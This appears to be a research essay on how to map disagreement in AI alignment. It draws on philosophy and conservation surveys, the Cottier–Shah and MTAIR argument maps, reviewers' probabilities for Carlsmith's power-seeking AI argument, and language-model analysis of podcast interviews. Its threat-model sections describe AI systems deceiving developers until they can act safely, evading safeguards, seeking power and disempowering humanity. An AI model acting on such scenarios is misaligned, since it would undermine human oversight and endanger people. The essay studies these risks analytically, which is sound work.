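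In *What Do Philosophers Believe?*, Bourget and Chalmers (2013) report that the strongest correlation between two answers was 0.56, between the view that there are moral facts and the view that moral judgements can be true or false. This is unsurprising, because the first view more or less requires the second. Most correlations were much weaker. The 50th strongest, out of 2,023 possible pairs of answers, was 0.24.

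A principal component analysis reduced the answers to seven components, a number from parallel analysis. Bourget and Chalmers named five of them. The table paraphrases the three beliefs most strongly associated with each one.

| Component | Beliefs with the highest loadings |
| --- | --- |
| Anti-naturalism | People have a free will that determinism would rule out (0.66); the mind is not purely physical (0.63); God exists (0.63) |
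| Objectivism/Platonism | Moral judgements can be true or false (0.74); there are moral facts (0.72); aesthetic value is objective (0.66) |
| Rationalism | Some knowledge does not rest on experience (0.79); some statements are true purely because of their meaning (0.72); reason matters more than experience as a source of knowledge (0.57) |
| Anti-realism | Truth depends on what people could know (0.65); science does not reveal a hidden reality (0.60); the external world is mental or unknowable (0.53) |
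| Externalism | What a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings (0.66); a belief's justification can depend on facts the believer is unaware of (0.64); seeing something real differs in kind from hallucinating it (0.55) |

These five components were fairly robust, since five methods of factor analysis gave essentially the same ones. The sixth and seventh changed with the method, and Bourget and Chalmers could not interpret them. The sixth linked a duty-based view of ethics to the belief that a person who steps into a teleporter dies.

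The components roughly matched labels that philosophers already used, but the labels predicted people's positions on them only moderately well. The survey asked directly whether people were naturalists, and the answer had a loading of 0.57 on anti-naturalism, so it shared only about a third of its variance with that component. Answers about free will, the mind and God had higher loadings. If alignment researchers are similar, asking them whether they are "Orthodox" or "Reform" would reveal less than asking about a few specific beliefs.

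"Externalism" may be partly an effect of wording. Three of its four main answers have "externalism" in their names, although one concerns thought, another justification and the third moral motivation. The survey gave these names without definitions, so philosophers who were unsure about one of the debates may have picked the familiar word, but they could also have answered that they didn't know the issue well enough.

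The five components account for 34% of the variance in answers to the 30 questions, and all seven account for 43%. Five components would account for about 17% even if the answers were unrelated, because five is a sixth of 30. Bourget and Chalmers therefore overstate the result when they conclude that views on the five issues appear to determine much of a philosopher's position on the 30 questions.

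In 2020, Bourget and Chalmers repeated their survey with 100 questions and a broader population of 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 (23%) took part. In *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), they report that the largest component accounted for 12.3% of the variance and the second for 8.8%. The largest combined rationalism with moral realism, which the earlier analysis had put in separate components. The second was harder to label but might be a science-friendly outlook.

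This doesn't mean philosophers had reorganised their beliefs. Seventy of the questions were new. Bourget and Chalmers had rotated the 2009 components but mention no rotation for the 2020 ones. They also filled in missing answers with estimates, which can make components look stronger than they are.

No single belief predicted the others well. The best predictors were belief in God and physicalism about the mind, which each explained 3.5% of the variance in the other answers. The ten most useful answers together explained 11.9%. Bourget and Chalmers also grouped the answers by how strongly they correlated, and found some small groups but no large ones. Because they grouped answers rather than philosophers, this doesn't show whether naturalists and anti-naturalists form two camps or the ends of a spectrum.

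### How well philosophers knew their colleagues

Alongside the 2009 survey, 216 of the same faculty members estimated how many of their colleagues held each view. Their estimates were off by an average of 15 percentage points, excluding people who chose none of the listed views. For example, they expected 68% to say that aesthetic value is subjective, but 46% did. They misidentified the most popular view on four of the 30 questions.

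On average, philosophers slightly underestimated how many of their colleagues shared their views. Their estimates were almost exactly right on some questions. For example, they expected 67% support for naturalism, and the true figure was 66%.

The philosophers' errors resemble those of AE Studio's respondents, who misjudged other alignment researchers' timelines. They are a reason to distrust any insider's sense of how large each camp is, such as Ngo's "gut level" judgement that the five groups were roughly equal in size. They are weaker evidence against the maps, because Bourget and Chalmers did not ask philosophers to guess which beliefs go together.

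### What changed in eleven years

To measure change, Bourget and Chalmers compared the 2009 results with the 2020 answers from 648 philosophers in a similar set of 100 departments. They also compared the two sets of answers from people who took part both times (about 340, judging by the published percentages). For each view, they calculated a "swing", its gain or loss in support after allowing for changes in how many people chose any of the listed views.

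The largest swing in the departments was 7.5 points, away from the view that the standards for knowing something are the same in every context. Among the people who answered twice, most swings were under 2 points. Bourget and Chalmers think this supports the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds.

But a small swing can hide many individual changes. In 2009, 34.7% of the returning philosophers thought that people can judge an act to be right without being at all motivated to do it, and the same share thought they can't. In 2020, both figures were 32.6%, so the swing was zero. Hardly anyone may have changed their answer, or many people may have switched sides in equal numbers. Counting the individuals who changed their answers would settle this, and Bourget and Chalmers have the data to do it.

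The largest swing among the returning philosophers may not be a change of mind at all. It concerned the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. The swing toward leaving the trolley alone was 5.9 points. The 2020 survey had also added a question about pushing a man off a footbridge to save five people, and philosophers who saw that question first were more reluctant to divert the trolley. Among those who took a side, 22.5% would have left it alone, compared with 10.8% of those who saw the footbridge later. (One table in the paper has these two groups the wrong way round, but the text and a more detailed table agree on the direction.)

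If half the philosophers saw the footbridge first, the new question would have raised the overall share by about 6 points. Among returning philosophers who took a side, the share rose from 7.7% to 13.7%, also 6 points, so question order could explain the whole change. An AI survey that adds questions between waves could produce a false trend in the same way, for instance by asking about deceptive AI just before asking for a P(doom).

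A field can also change without its members changing their minds. The departments moved 4.3 points toward the view that some knowledge does not rest on experience, while the returning philosophers moved 1.5 points away from it. Bourget and Chalmers attribute much of the difference between the two groups to younger faculty who had not taken the 2009 survey. AI Impacts surveyed different participants each time, so its results can't separate the effect of new people entering the field from that of existing members changing their minds.

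It is also unclear whether expertise changes people's views. In 2020, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Studying the arguments may have convinced some of them, but believers also have more reason to choose the subject. Similarly, the worried safety researchers in Field's survey may have become worried through their work, or chosen it because they were already worried.

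Neither survey identified a crux. Theists were more likely than atheists to believe in the kind of free will that determinism would rule out (a correlation of 0.39 in 2009), but nobody asked the theists whether losing their faith would change their minds about free will. Bourget and Chalmers could partly test for cruxes by checking whether philosophers who took both surveys and changed their answer to one question also tended to change their answers to related ones, but they did not report doing so.

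### The quarrel over new conservation

In 2012, Peter Kareiva, Michelle Marvier and others began to argue for a "new conservation" that would benefit people, protect nature in landscapes that people have altered, and work with corporations. Michael Soulé and other critics argued for protecting nature for its own sake, above all in wild places. A few prominent people wrote most of the articles in this debate, which made it look like a choice between two sets of views.

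Holmes, Sandbrook and Fisher (2016), in *Understanding conservationists’ perspectives on the new‐conservation debate*, used Q methodology to find out whether other conservationists thought in the same two ways. At a conference in France in 2015, 30 people each ranked 38 statements from the published debate. The rankings produced three viewpoints, defined by nine, nine and seven people, and the other five did not clearly belong to any. The table gives shortened versions of seven statements and their places in the composite sorts, from −4 to +4.

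| Statement | Market scepticism (9) | Traditional conservation 2.0 (9) | Nearly new conservation (7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservation should work with capitalism | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| Corporations can be a positive force | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| Conserving nature for its own sake should be a goal | 0 | +3 | −1 |
| Most goals require strictly protected areas | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| Pristine nature does not exist | +3 | −2 | +3 |
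| Highly modified landscapes have no significant conservation value | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| Conservation should do no harm to poor people | +2 | 0 | +4 |

Both public camps appeared, but in milder forms. The traditionalists valued nature for its own sake, but firmly denied that heavily modified landscapes have little value. The "nearly new" conservationists were friendly to corporations, but they ranked not harming poor people above improving everyone's well-being, which they scored at 0.

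The market sceptics did not fit either camp. They agreed with the new conservationists that pristine nature does not exist and that strictly protected areas are often unnecessary, but they were the most hostile to capitalism. Holmes and colleagues found this viewpoint almost completely absent from the published debate, even though the statements participants sorted came from that debate. It could still emerge because a Q-sort lets people combine statements in ways that few published authors have. Finding such overlooked combinations would be useful in the alignment debate, where David Krueger, for example, holds views from both of Aaronson's camps.

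Holmes and colleagues also suggest that many conservationists hold the market-sceptical view, but their study couldn't show this because they recruited people for variety and looked for some who already had a position on the debate. The conference also featured a debate between Kareiva and the economist Clive Spash, a critic of market-based conservation, which may have made the issue unusually prominent. Spash received a standing ovation from much of the audience. Holmes and colleagues recommended a survey to find out how common each viewpoint was.

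### From 30 conservationists to 9,264

Sandbrook, Fisher and colleagues (2019) ran such a survey online for *The global conservation movement is diverse but not divided*. Between March 2017 and May 2018, 9,264 conservationists in 149 countries gave usable answers, rating almost the same 38 statements on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The team advertised the survey through mailing lists and social media, so the sample is not representative.

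Sandbrook and colleagues divided the respondents at random into three groups of 3,088. They ran the same exploratory factor analysis on two of the groups, to see whether the results agreed, and checked the chosen model on the third. The usual statistical criteria allowed up to five factors. They chose three, partly because these were the easiest to interpret and appeared in both exploratory groups.

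- "People-centred conservation" covers duties to poor people and giving a voice to those whom conservation affects. Only 5.4% of respondents were on the unfavourable side of neutral.
- "Science-led ecocentrism" covers protecting biodiversity, setting goals by science and conserving nature for its own sake. Only 2.3% were unfavourable.
- "Conservation through capitalism" covers corporations, markets and economic growth. Here 28.1% were unfavourable.

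Conservationists' scores on these factors were not strongly correlated, and Sandbrook and colleagues found no evidence of distinct clusters when they compared 126 models with different numbers and shapes of clusters. If most conservationists had belonged to the two public camps, the scores would have been strongly correlated and would have formed two clusters.

Markets and corporations had separated the small Q study's viewpoints most consistently, and they were also the subject of the survey's most contentious factor. The overlooked combination was also common. In the survey, 28.1% of respondents were unfavourable to conservation through capitalism and only 5.4% to people-centred conservation, so at least 22.7% must have opposed the former without opposing the latter.

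But the three viewpoints did not become three clusters, and they do not match the three factors one to one. Market sceptics and nearly new conservationists, for example, are at opposite ends of the capitalism factor. Differences over conserving nature for its own sake also looked large in the Q study, while hardly anyone in the survey opposed science-led ecocentrism. Both results can be true, because people who agree with that goal in a survey may still rank it below others in a Q-sort.

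For the same reason, "not divided" may be too optimistic. Sandbrook and colleagues acknowledge that they did not force anyone to choose between protecting species and helping people, which is where a real conflict would appear. Their search for clusters also used only the 19 of 38 statements that remained in the final model, listed in their table of loadings. They dropped the others because they were not tied strongly enough to a single factor. The dropped statements included the most polarising one, that it is acceptable to displace people to make space for protected areas.

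Opinions also varied by region. Respondents from Africa, Asia, and South and Central America tended to support people-centred conservation more strongly, and those from North America and Oceania tended to support science-led ecocentrism more strongly. Milner-Gulland's *The global conservation movement is divided but not diverse* reverses the survey's title to draw attention to such differences. Most of the leading figures in the published debate were senior North Americans, so the debate was a poor guide to opinion across the field.

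Neither study shows what would change a conservationist's mind. The role of corporations is the best candidate for a crux because it divides people and is partly a factual question. However, evidence that corporate partnerships save species might not persuade the market sceptics. They placed the statement that conservation goals should rest on ethical values at +4, and they worried that economic reasons for conservation would displace other motives. Many of the differences may also be in emphasis. *When and how to use Q methodology to understand perspectives in conservation* describes an earlier Q study in which few conservationists wholly embraced or rejected market-based tools. They differed mainly in whether they stressed the tools' potential or drawbacks.

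### Where the comparison with AI risk is weak

None of these studies collected probability estimates. A philosopher who "accepts" atheism gets the same score whether they are 90% or 99.99% sure, and some of the best-known estimates of P(doom) are equally far apart. Many of the conservation statements are about what people should value or do, so no future event will show who was right. Disputes about AI also involve values, but they depend on predictions as well, such as whether AI systems will deceive their developers, and researchers may be able to check some of these.

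The evidence about AI also changes much faster than in philosophy or conservation. Arguments about free will were much the same in 2020 as in 2009, so we can't infer much from the stability of philosophers' views about how stable alignment researchers' views will be. Sandbrook and colleagues could collect answers for 14 months without much risk that the subject would change. In the AI Impacts surveys, by contrast, timelines shortened by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. If a survey of AI researchers stayed open for 14 months, early and late respondents might disagree only because the late ones had seen newer systems.

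Finally, alignment research is a much smaller field. With 931 philosophers, a correlation of 0.064 was enough to be significant at the 5% level, but with the 125 or so people in AE Studio's survey, the threshold would be about 0.18. Splitting them into three groups, as Sandbrook and colleagues did, would leave about 42 people in each, too few for a reliable factor analysis. Anonymity is also harder to protect. Sandbrook and colleagues withheld their data to protect 9,264 people, and in a field with only a few leading figures, a job title and a handful of unusual opinions could identify someone.

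## Argument maps drawn by researchers

An argument map is meant to show which conclusions rest on which beliefs, whereas the surveys of philosophers and conservationists showed only which beliefs go together. To build one, a researcher collects the claims people make in a debate, puts each in a box, and draws an arrow from one box to another wherever the first claim is a reason to accept or reject the second. A reader can start from a claim they have an opinion about and follow the arrows to see what that opinion supports. Two people who reach different conclusions can also trace the arrows back to an earlier claim they disagree about, which may be a shared crux.

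### Cottier and Shah's diagram

In 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a map of the alignment debate in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*. The map connects disputed hypotheses to arguments, research approaches and catastrophe scenarios. Each hypothesis is a question, and the arrows leaving it are labelled Yes, No or Defer. People defer if they think the question is still too unclear to answer.

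One path begins with "Agentive AGI?", the question of whether the first AGI will behave like a single, goal-directed agent. The main alternative is a large collection of separate AI services, none of which pursues long-term goals. Someone who answers Yes has more reason to answer Yes to "Inconspicuous failure?", the question of whether a catastrophic failure would be overwhelmingly hard to recognise or anticipate. The reasoning is that a goal-directed system would find a way around each safeguard and might deceive people until it could act safely. A second Yes supports the aim of "(near) proof-level assurance", something close to a proof that a system is aligned.

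Someone who answers No to the first question has less reason to fear hidden failures and can rely more on noticing and correcting problems. Someone who defers would first want to clarify what "agent" means.

The map also shows how people can agree for different reasons. One person may favour foundational research, which seeks a deeper theory of intelligence, because they doubt that existing machine learning techniques will scale to human-level AI. Another may expect the techniques to scale but think that aligning the resulting AI will require deep insights. A survey of research preferences would group them together, though only the first would have a reason to switch if the techniques kept scaling.

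Cottier and Shah warn that the arrows stand for soft evidence, not logical implication, and that readers may disagree with the reasoning written beside them. They left out premises that few people in AI safety disputed, and chose hypotheses that interested them and were closely connected to AI systems working against humans. One reader pointed out that this excluded deliberate misuse of AI and the question of whether AI researchers will be careful by default. Researchers in Ngo's mainstream cluster, who typically worry more about misuse than misalignment, would find little of their own reasoning on the map.

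Another reader asked why an arrow ran from agentive AI to humans being economically outcompeted. A mapmaker replied, a few months after the map was made, that the original reason was no longer certain. An arrow the reader had suggested instead seemed too weak to include within the diagram's "clutter budget". So an arrow may be missing only because there was no room for it.

### From a diagram to a model

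The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project tried to turn a map like this into a quantitative model. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led it, initially with a year of funding from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), covers more ground than Cottier and Shah did, including analogies with other kinds of intelligence, paths to advanced AI and several ways of losing control of it.

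An arrow in this model means that information about one box should change the probability of another, whether or not the first causes the second. A wet pavement is evidence of rain, for example, but doesn't cause it. One chain in the model starts with whether an advanced AI system will act as an agent. This affects whether the system would try to modify itself or design successors, which affects how quickly AI capabilities could grow, and so how likely a catastrophe is.

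The plan was for experts to supply the probabilities. Software would then draw many random samples from them and count how often each kind of catastrophe occurred. Users could replace an expert's numbers with their own and see what changed. This would be a convenient way to look for cruxes.

The MTAIR team produced the qualitative map and an initial version of the software that can take probabilities. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, part of a later project to automate such maps, notes that a demonstration of the software used Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. But in *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the team was still asking readers what would be useful and how to get numbers from experts. The later project's *Preface* says MTAIR showed that these arguments could be formally modelled, "even if arduously manual".

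Part of the difficulty is that a full model needs so many numbers. If a yes-or-no question depends on three others, an expert has to give eight probabilities for it, one for each combination of answers. If it depends on six others, the expert needs to give 64.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument needs only six numbers because it is a single chain. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith considers what he calls APS systems. These outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or hacking. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true. By 2070:

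1. **Timelines (65%).** It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. **Incentives (80%).** There are strong incentives to build them.
3. **Alignment difficulty (40%).** It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. **High-impact failures (65%).** Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage.
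5. **Disempowerment (40%).** This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. **Catastrophe (95%).** Humanity's disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

The third premise is narrower than the usual claim that alignment is difficult. Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any conditions. He is less sure that systems with dangerous flaws would look attractive to deploy, since testing should reveal many of the flaws unless the systems hide them. On the fifth premise, he notes that $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less harm than disempowering everyone.

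Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises gives about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six. His central estimate varied from about 1% to 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%, without giving new probabilities for the premises. In his replies to a review by Nate Soares of MIRI, he had said he might revise the fifth premise, because worlds where AI does a trillion dollars of damage may tend to be those where it takes over completely. If he had changed only that premise, its probability would have had to rise from 40% to about 78% to bring the product to 10%.

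### How much of a gap each premise explains

When two people put numbers on the same premises, we can calculate how much each premise contributes to the gap between their conclusions. Suppose A and B assign the following numbers to four premises.

| Premise | A | B | A divided by B | Share of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.33 | 44% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 56% |
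| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| **Product** | **0.168** | **0.024** | **7** | **100%** |

A's conclusion is seven times as probable as B's, and 7 is 2.33 times 3. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the second premise's share is

$$\frac{\log 2.33}{\log 7} = 44\%$$

and the third premise accounts for the other 56%. Subtraction would miss this difference, because A and B are 0.4 apart on both premises.

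Logarithms also avoid the asymmetry in Ruth and Omar's case, where the effect of settling a question depended on who turned out to be right. A's product would fall by 9.6 points if A adopted B's answer to the second premise, but B's would rise by only 3.2 points if B adopted A's answer. In both cases, the product would change by a factor of 2.33, so its logarithm would change by the same amount.

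### Where the reviewers part

Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer at the time, asked other people to review the report and assign their own probabilities to its premises. *Alignment report reviewer questions* described the claims as imprecise and asked only for "a loose sense" of what the reviewers believed. Nine of the twelve public reviews include a usable probability for every premise. They are by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Ben Levinstein, Neel Nanda, Christian Tarsney, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, David Thorstad and an anonymous software engineer. The last column of the table gives each person's own overall estimate, which need not equal the product of their probabilities for the premises.

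| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
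| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Kokotajlo's product is about 108 times Garfinkel's. On the log scale, alignment difficulty accounts for 34% of that gap, disempowerment for 25% and timelines for 20%.

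The same calculation can cover all 28 pairs of reviewers if we leave out Thorstad and weight each pair by the square of its log gap. No single premise explains most of the disagreement. Disempowerment and alignment difficulty account for about 25% each, timelines for 20%, high-impact failures for 17%, catastrophe for 11% and incentives for 2%. Settling whether there will be strong incentives to build APS systems would therefore hardly narrow the disagreement.

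Two of Thorstad's estimates, 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment, would dominate the calculation because they account for 84% of the log gap between Thorstad and Carlsmith. This is a weakness of the log scale. Moving from 0.1% to 0.2% closes as much of the gap as moving from 40% to 80%, although few people could explain why they believe 0.1% rather than 0.2%.

People whose totals match can also disagree about the premises. The philosopher David Wallace, who gave no number for the last premise, had the same overall estimate as the engineer, 2%. But Wallace's was low mainly because he put only a 10% chance on APS systems being feasible by 2070. If he became certain of that premise, the product of his other numbers would be about 17%. The engineer already put 90% on it and expected warning signs and corrections to prevent high-impact failures. Faster AI progress should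 therefore worry Wallace much more than the engineer, a difference that an ordinary survey of P(doom) would not show.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events. Their combined answers from May 2023 multiply to 42% for the first three premises, twice Carlsmith's 21%, and to 0.5% for the last three, compared with his 25%. They thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would have reason to build dangerous systems and would find safe ones much harder to make, but much less likely that the result would be a catastrophe.

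Changing a premise's probability changes the product, but it may not change what the person believes. If evidence raised the probability of one premise, someone with a firm sense of the total might lower another to compensate. The numbers can also go out of date. Aschenbrenner, who put only 25% on APS systems being feasible by 2070, later wrote *Situational Awareness*, one of the readings in Field's survey.

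### Splitting and merging premises

The shares depend on where the mapmaker divides the argument. Aschenbrenner and the engineer were both optimistic about people correcting the problem, and differed mainly about when. But they seem to disagree sharply when the map splits this into the fourth and fifth premises. Aschenbrenner gave 65% to high-impact failures and 20% to disempowerment after that, while the engineer gave 10% and 90%. If the two premises are merged, Aschenbrenner's answer is 13% and the engineer's is 9%.

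Merging them also changes which premise looks most important. Among the eight reviewers, the merged premise accounts for 42% of the disagreement, far more than alignment difficulty does. Someone who switched from the six-premise version to the merged one might therefore study how societies respond to accidents instead of looking for evidence about alignment.

Carlsmith's appendix has a three-premise version of the argument, with 65% for timelines, 35% for alignment difficulty and 20% for everything afterwards. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%. The last premise accounts for 55% of the log gap between their overall probabilities. Soares also answered the six-premise version, where alignment difficulty accounts for 31% of the log gap and disempowerment for 33%.

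Rewording a premise can matter as much as splitting it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) replaces Carlsmith's premise, which compares how hard it is to build two kinds of system, with the claim that some capable AI systems will develop goals misaligned with human goals. Someone could consistently assign 40% to Carlsmith's premise and 90% to this one, because a single misaligned system would make the second claim true.

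### Do long products come out too low?

Splitting a premise into steps should not change the total. If A's third premise, at 0.6, consists of two steps, their probabilities should multiply to 0.6. But A may think 0.7 is reasonable for each step, which gives 0.49 and lowers A's total from 16.8% to 13.7%.

Soares argues that Carlsmith's total suffers from the "multi-stage fallacy". Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will put roughly 50% on each and end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the argument is about. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's total of 5% is between the two.

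The mistake is easier to make when a hidden cause affects several steps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world's institutions are incompetent. If they are, each of three safeguards has a 90% chance of failing, and otherwise each has a 10% chance. Each safeguard fails half the time overall, so a careless forecaster would multiply the three 50% chances together and get 12.5%. The true chance that all three fail is 36.5%. Once the first has failed, the institutions are probably incompetent, so the second has an 82% chance of failing. If the second also fails, the third has an 89% chance of failing.

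Several of the reviewers' numbers fit this explanation. Soares's answers multiply to 77% with three premises but 69% with six. Kokotajlo's multiply to 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%. In the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Garfinkel was surprised that his answers implied only 0.4%, and said he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. He thought the number of steps might have biased his estimate downward, and Carlsmith was sympathetic to this idea. The superforecasters' combined answers multiply to 0.2%, but they put the overall probability at 1%. Their gap is weaker evidence, because combined answers to separate questions need not multiply to the combined total even if every forecaster is consistent.

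Carlsmith replied to Soares that some arguments do depend on many things all being true. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it is correct to multiply the probabilities of the steps. A good map divides an argument where its uncertainties are and states any hidden cause, such as incompetent institutions, as a separate premise. Carlsmith also thought that three premises were close to the minimum, since AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it, and that using fewer could hide how much has to happen.

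Carlsmith's appendix also restates the argument as steps toward safety, which gives about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. Soares was not reassured, because in that version any one of the steps is enough for humanity to survive. He suggested a version in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture, all at once. Reasonable-sounding probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions give a 22.5% chance of survival.

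Carlsmith replied that survival doesn't strictly need all three, since a less competent field, for instance, might still solve an easy problem. This is a good objection to the 77.5%, but the example still shows that choosing which outcome has to pass every step can matter more than anyone's evidence. A forecaster could work through both versions and try to reconcile them, as Soares recommends.

The bias is probably real, but it doesn't explain most of the disagreement. Garfinkel's surprise suggests an error of about a factor of five, while Kokotajlo's overall estimate is more than 160 times Garfinkel's 0.4%. Asking for the total directly also has drawbacks. Jakub Krys, discussing how to model cybersecurity risks from AI, defended breaking the question down because experts in his workshops had found narrower questions easier to answer. But easier questions don't guarantee a more accurate total,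 so it makes sense to ask for both the total and its parts.

### People who would draw a different map

Some reviewers objected to the argument's framing as well as its numbers. Lifland thought Carlsmith's premises lead people to ask whether one particular system would disempower humanity. He preferred to ask how the world could reach a state in which nobody ever deploys such a system, which is harder to achieve when many companies and governments could build one. Carlsmith agreed that this kind of state matters, but thought a wider focus on good outcomes would bring in too many other questions, such as whether humans would misuse aligned AI. Garfinkel was wary of relying on the idea that AI systems have "objectives". Someone with that doubt can express it only by giving a premise a lower probability, which doesn't show the reason for the doubt.

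The same problem affects people who doubt that AI will transform society. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that their dispute with "transformationalists", who expect profound change, is mostly philosophical and not technical. They identify three questions that divide the two camps:

- whether intelligence without biology is possible, and whether we could recognise it
- how far ahead it is sensible to make predictions about technology
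- whether innovation will accelerate, continue steadily or stagnate.

On Carlsmith's map, the answers to all three questions would mostly be combined into one number for timelines. The second question is a particular problem, because some sceptics think long-range predictions about technology are not meaningful. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for instance, limited an analysis of AI's effects to the next ten years. Someone who consistently rejects long-range predictions can't give a probability for 2070, so a comparison of reviewers' numbers would leave them out.

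Fisher and Severini say that these questions are not open to scientific proof, but people's answers can lead to predictions that turn out wrong. Theodore Modis, a critic of the idea that progress is exponential, expects growth to level off in an S-shaped curve. In 2005, he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%. Fisher and Severini give a figure of about 92% and rising for the United States. Modis had called the forecast notional, and one failure doesn't refute S-curves in general, but the failure is evidence about how well people can predict where a curve will flatten.

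In 2026, a forum user tried to map the field starting from its open problems instead of a catastrophe. The user listed 11 problems, such as corrigibility (keeping AI systems open to human correction), reduced them to propositions that could be true or false, and recorded which research agendas provided evidence on each. After looking for counterexamples, the user split some of the problems. In "debate", for example, two AI systems argue and a judge decides who is right. Even if this usually favours the truth, someone may have manipulated the judge, so the user separated whether correction works from whether the correction process is free from interference.

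The user also wrote parts of the map in Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. A reader objected that the debate results were trivial because they showed little more than that a mistaken judge can reach a mistaken verdict. The reader also didn't see how the results were a crux for anything. The user conceded much of this. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from its premises, but the map's central propositions were assumptions, which still need other evidence.

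In the first version of the map, working out what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed looked like a separate route to alignment that could bypass five other cruxes. The user revised the map in August 2026 after feedback from readers, and no longer considered this approach a separate route.

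## Argument maps extracted from interviews by language models

Carlsmith's reviewers could be compared because they all put numbers on the same six premises. Most people in the AI debate have never done this, but many have explained their views at length in interviews. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) had language models read hundreds of interviews, break each guest's argument into premises, and look for the premises on which optimists and pessimists disagree. A September 2026 revision of the study added a debate about AI companionship.

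### From an interview to a chain of premises

The study uses interviews from almost every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Guests typically talk for two to three hours. Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. From the summaries, they extracted 1,943 relevant conclusions and the premises behind them, which they sorted into five types.

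| Type of premise | What it claims | Example from a guest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual | Something is or was the case | With existential risks, there is no second chance |
| Forecast | Something will happen | Superintelligence will arrive gradually |
| Causal | One thing causes, prevents or influences another | Making AI systems better makes them more controllable |
| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | Moving people from worse jobs to better ones is desirable |
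| Definitional | A term has a certain meaning | True connection means being deeply seen and understood |

Three operators link the premises into a chain. Suppose Omar, the more pessimistic of the two invented researchers, says in an interview that AI companies are racing each other and that races make companies skip safety tests. A "combination" joins these two premises, because neither supports the forecast alone. An "implication" leads from them to the forecast that some company will release a dangerous system. An "evaluation" connects the forecast to the judgement that this would be terrible. Omar may never state that judgement because it is obvious, but the models can add it and mark it as implicit, on the assumption that guests are trying to be coherent.

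Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each task separately. A third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers with the source text and made the final decision. The models also labelled each conclusion by topic, and as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic. Then they compared every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one, in three steps:

1. Could one person hold both conclusions? If so, the pair is not a real disagreement.
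2. If not, which premises make incompatible claims about the same thing? Each clash is a "divergence", and the models gave it one of the five types.
3. Would the divergence disappear if the two guests settled another one? If so, it is "derivative". Otherwise it is a "root". A pair can have several roots.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Truong and colleagues illustrate the method with Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who are at opposite extremes on P(doom). LeCun concluded that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI and can manage them through gradual development and countermeasures. Yampolskiy concluded that superintelligence is effectively impossible to control in the long run, because nobody can guarantee permanent safety. The language models identified seven divergences between the two.

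| What they disagree about | Type | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will AI develop gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? | Forecast | Root |
| Can good AI systems counter rogue ones, so that failures are recoverable? | Causal | Root |
| Does the historical pattern of countermeasures apply to risks with no second chance? | Factual | Root |
| Can guardrails added step by step make AI lastingly safe? | Causal | Derivative |
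| Can anyone guarantee that a guardrail such as "obey humans" will hold? | Factual | Derivative |
| Does making AI more capable make it more controllable? | Causal | Derivative |
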